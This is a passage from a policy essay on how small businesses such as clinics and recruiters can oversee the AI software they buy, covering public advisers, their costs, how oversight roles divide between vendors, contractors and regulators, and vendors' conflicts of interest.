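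The first four companies Britain designated as critical third parties, in July 2026, were cloud businesses belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. In January, a parliamentary committee had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). Banks can use AI models through the designated cloud companies, but the regulators oversee only specific services that matter to the whole financial system, so it is unclear how much of this AI they cover.

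A supplier's place on these lists depends on how much damage its failure would do, not on how many people it employs. This avoids the problem of French firms that claimed to have 49 employees. A health regulator could use the same approach to supervise a vendor with 30 staff if a thousand clinics depended on its software.

The clinic gets nothing from the present arrangements because it isn't a financial firm. The insurer with 5,000 staff benefits, but mainly when an emergency stops the service. The arrangements probably wouldn't help if its summaries arrived on time with facts missing, because the cloud would still be working. Wraight notes that financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers. The government expects the list to stay short, which makes sense for cloud computing but would leave out most of the specialised software that small firms use.

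### Public advisers

The American government already pays for workplace safety advice for small firms. OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program sends consultants, usually from state agencies or universities, to small and medium-sized businesses that ask for help. The visit is free and confidential, and the consultant doesn't issue fines. In return, the employer must agree to correct any serious hazard. If the employer refuses, the consultant can refer the case to inspectors.

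A similar visit about AI could help the clinic write the procedure it lacks. Owners might be more open with an adviser than with an inspector, particularly about staff who use chatbots without permission. But the evidence that advice prevents accidents is weaker than the evidence that inspections do. California chose workplaces for inspection at random, while employers who ask for a consultation have usually already decided to improve, so their injury rates might have fallen without the advice.

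Industrial extension services advise firms on how to run their business. In the United States, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership supports centres that help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their processes. The economist Ronald Jarmin estimated in 1999 that labour productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more from 1987 to 1992 in plants that used such services than in similar plants that didn't. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how one adjusts for the plants having chosen to take part. It would be harder to show that an AI oversight service works, because prevented accidents are harder to measure than productivity.

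A service that sends advisers to small firms would be fairly cheap. If an adviser costs $150,000 a year and makes 200 visits, each visit costs $750. The UK has about 111,000 small businesses that use AI. Visiting each of them once every five years would take 111 advisers and cost about $17 million a year. Covering the 450,000 micro businesses as well would take another 450 advisers and about $68 million more a year. Many of those firms don't need a visit, and the service could start with clinics, recruiters and lenders.

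Small firms can't use public support they haven't heard of. In the OECD's survey, 16.5% of small firms had received public support for digitalisation. Of those that hadn't, 65% didn't know it existed, 21% felt no need for it and 13% found the application too complicated. Small firms in general are probably even less aware of it. Training reached only 1% of firms in Greece, 3% in Japan and 4% in Korea, the three countries with enough responses to measure it.

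Advisers might reach more firms by working through people whom owners already trust. When DSIT asked businesses where they got information about cyber security, 27% named outside consultants or providers and only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's own experts. An adviser who trained 100 IT contractors with 53 customers each could reach 5,300 firms, about as many as the adviser could visit in 26 years. But the contractors might also use the training to sell firms things they don't need.

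### Who should hold each part?

No outside body can supply all four parts of oversight capacity, but each part has a natural place.

| Part | Who is best placed to hold it | What the small firm must still do |
|---|---|---|
| A person who knows good work and the system's weak points | The firm's own staff for the work, the software vendor for the weak points | Read the output and learn where it tends to fail |
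| Information | The software vendor | Correct errors inside the software and allow some records for testing |
| Authority | The owner for the firm's own use, the vendor and a regulator for all customers | Decide who can switch the system off, and tell staff |
| A procedure for failures | An IT contractor or public adviser, who can adapt one template for many firms | Keep a copy, practise it and know whom to call |

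Model providers, insurance companies and certifiers don't appear in the table because they mainly push others to do their part. A model provider should warn vendors before it changes a model. An insurance company could refuse to cover a vendor that doesn't test updates. A certifier can tell the clinic which vendors test updates.

The division works less well for the recruitment agency. The ranker's vendor could count who reaches the shortlist across all its customers, whereas the agency may have too few applicants for a reliable count. But the vendor often doesn't know which applicants had career breaks or belonged to a minority, and the law may restrict it from collecting this information. A public adviser could give the agency a simple spreadsheet for the count, but the agency would still have to fill it in.

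The arrangement fails entirely for a firm that pastes documents into a free chatbot, because the firm has no vendor that counts corrections and probably no contract that covers AI. The owner has the authority to stop using the chatbot but has nobody to point out when it might be time to stop.

### What if the overseers have something to sell?

If vendors and contractors did these jobs, a few companies would have power over their customers and a financial interest in the content of their own reports. For example, suppose a thousand clinics each pay the note-taking vendor $5,000 a year, and it finds the lost allergies a week after the update. By then, doctors would have signed about 750 notes with an allergy missing. If the vendor announced the fault and lost 5% of its customers, it would lose $250,000 a year. If it repaired the software quietly, it would lose nothing, and nobody would correct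 the 750 notes.

Vendors have some reason to be honest about faults, because a patient's lawyer might uncover one later, and a vendor that had hidden it would be in far more trouble. But a 30-person company that is short of money may hide the fault anyway. A legal duty to tell affected customers would make hiding it riskier, especially if employees could safely report breaches.

Certifiers have a conflict of interest too, because the company that wants the certificate usually pays for it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to randomly chosen factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and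 the factories then polluted less. A regulator could do the same for AI by charging vendors a fee and choosing who tests them.

A clinic's dependence on its vendor is harder to fix than a vendor's dishonesty. Once a vendor holds the clinic's logs, test results and correction history, the clinic can't easily leave, even if it no longer trusts the product. Small firms also tend to assume that well-known vendors are safe. In DSIT's survey, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. This favours the biggest vendors, as happened with websites under the GDPR. Lawmakers could require vendors to let customers take their records with them when they leave, which would help both the clinic and smaller competitors.

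The overseers can also fail together. When the contractor Irregular left test systems connected to the internet, the same kind of mistake affected several of the world's leading AI developers. If most vendors hired one company to test their updates, a mistake by that company could likewise affect many of them at once. It would be worth paying for a second tester that uses different methods, even if that tester is slightly worse than the first.

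The objection is right about the danger, but keeping vendors out of oversight would not remove it. The vendor already holds the logs and controls the updates, and the clinic can't afford to produce that information itself. It would be better to have someone besides the vendor see it too. Doctors could send a copy of each serious correction to a health regulator, which could notice a pattern across a thousand clinics from only a few corrections at each. If the vendor then didn't report the problem, the regulator would know that something was wrong.
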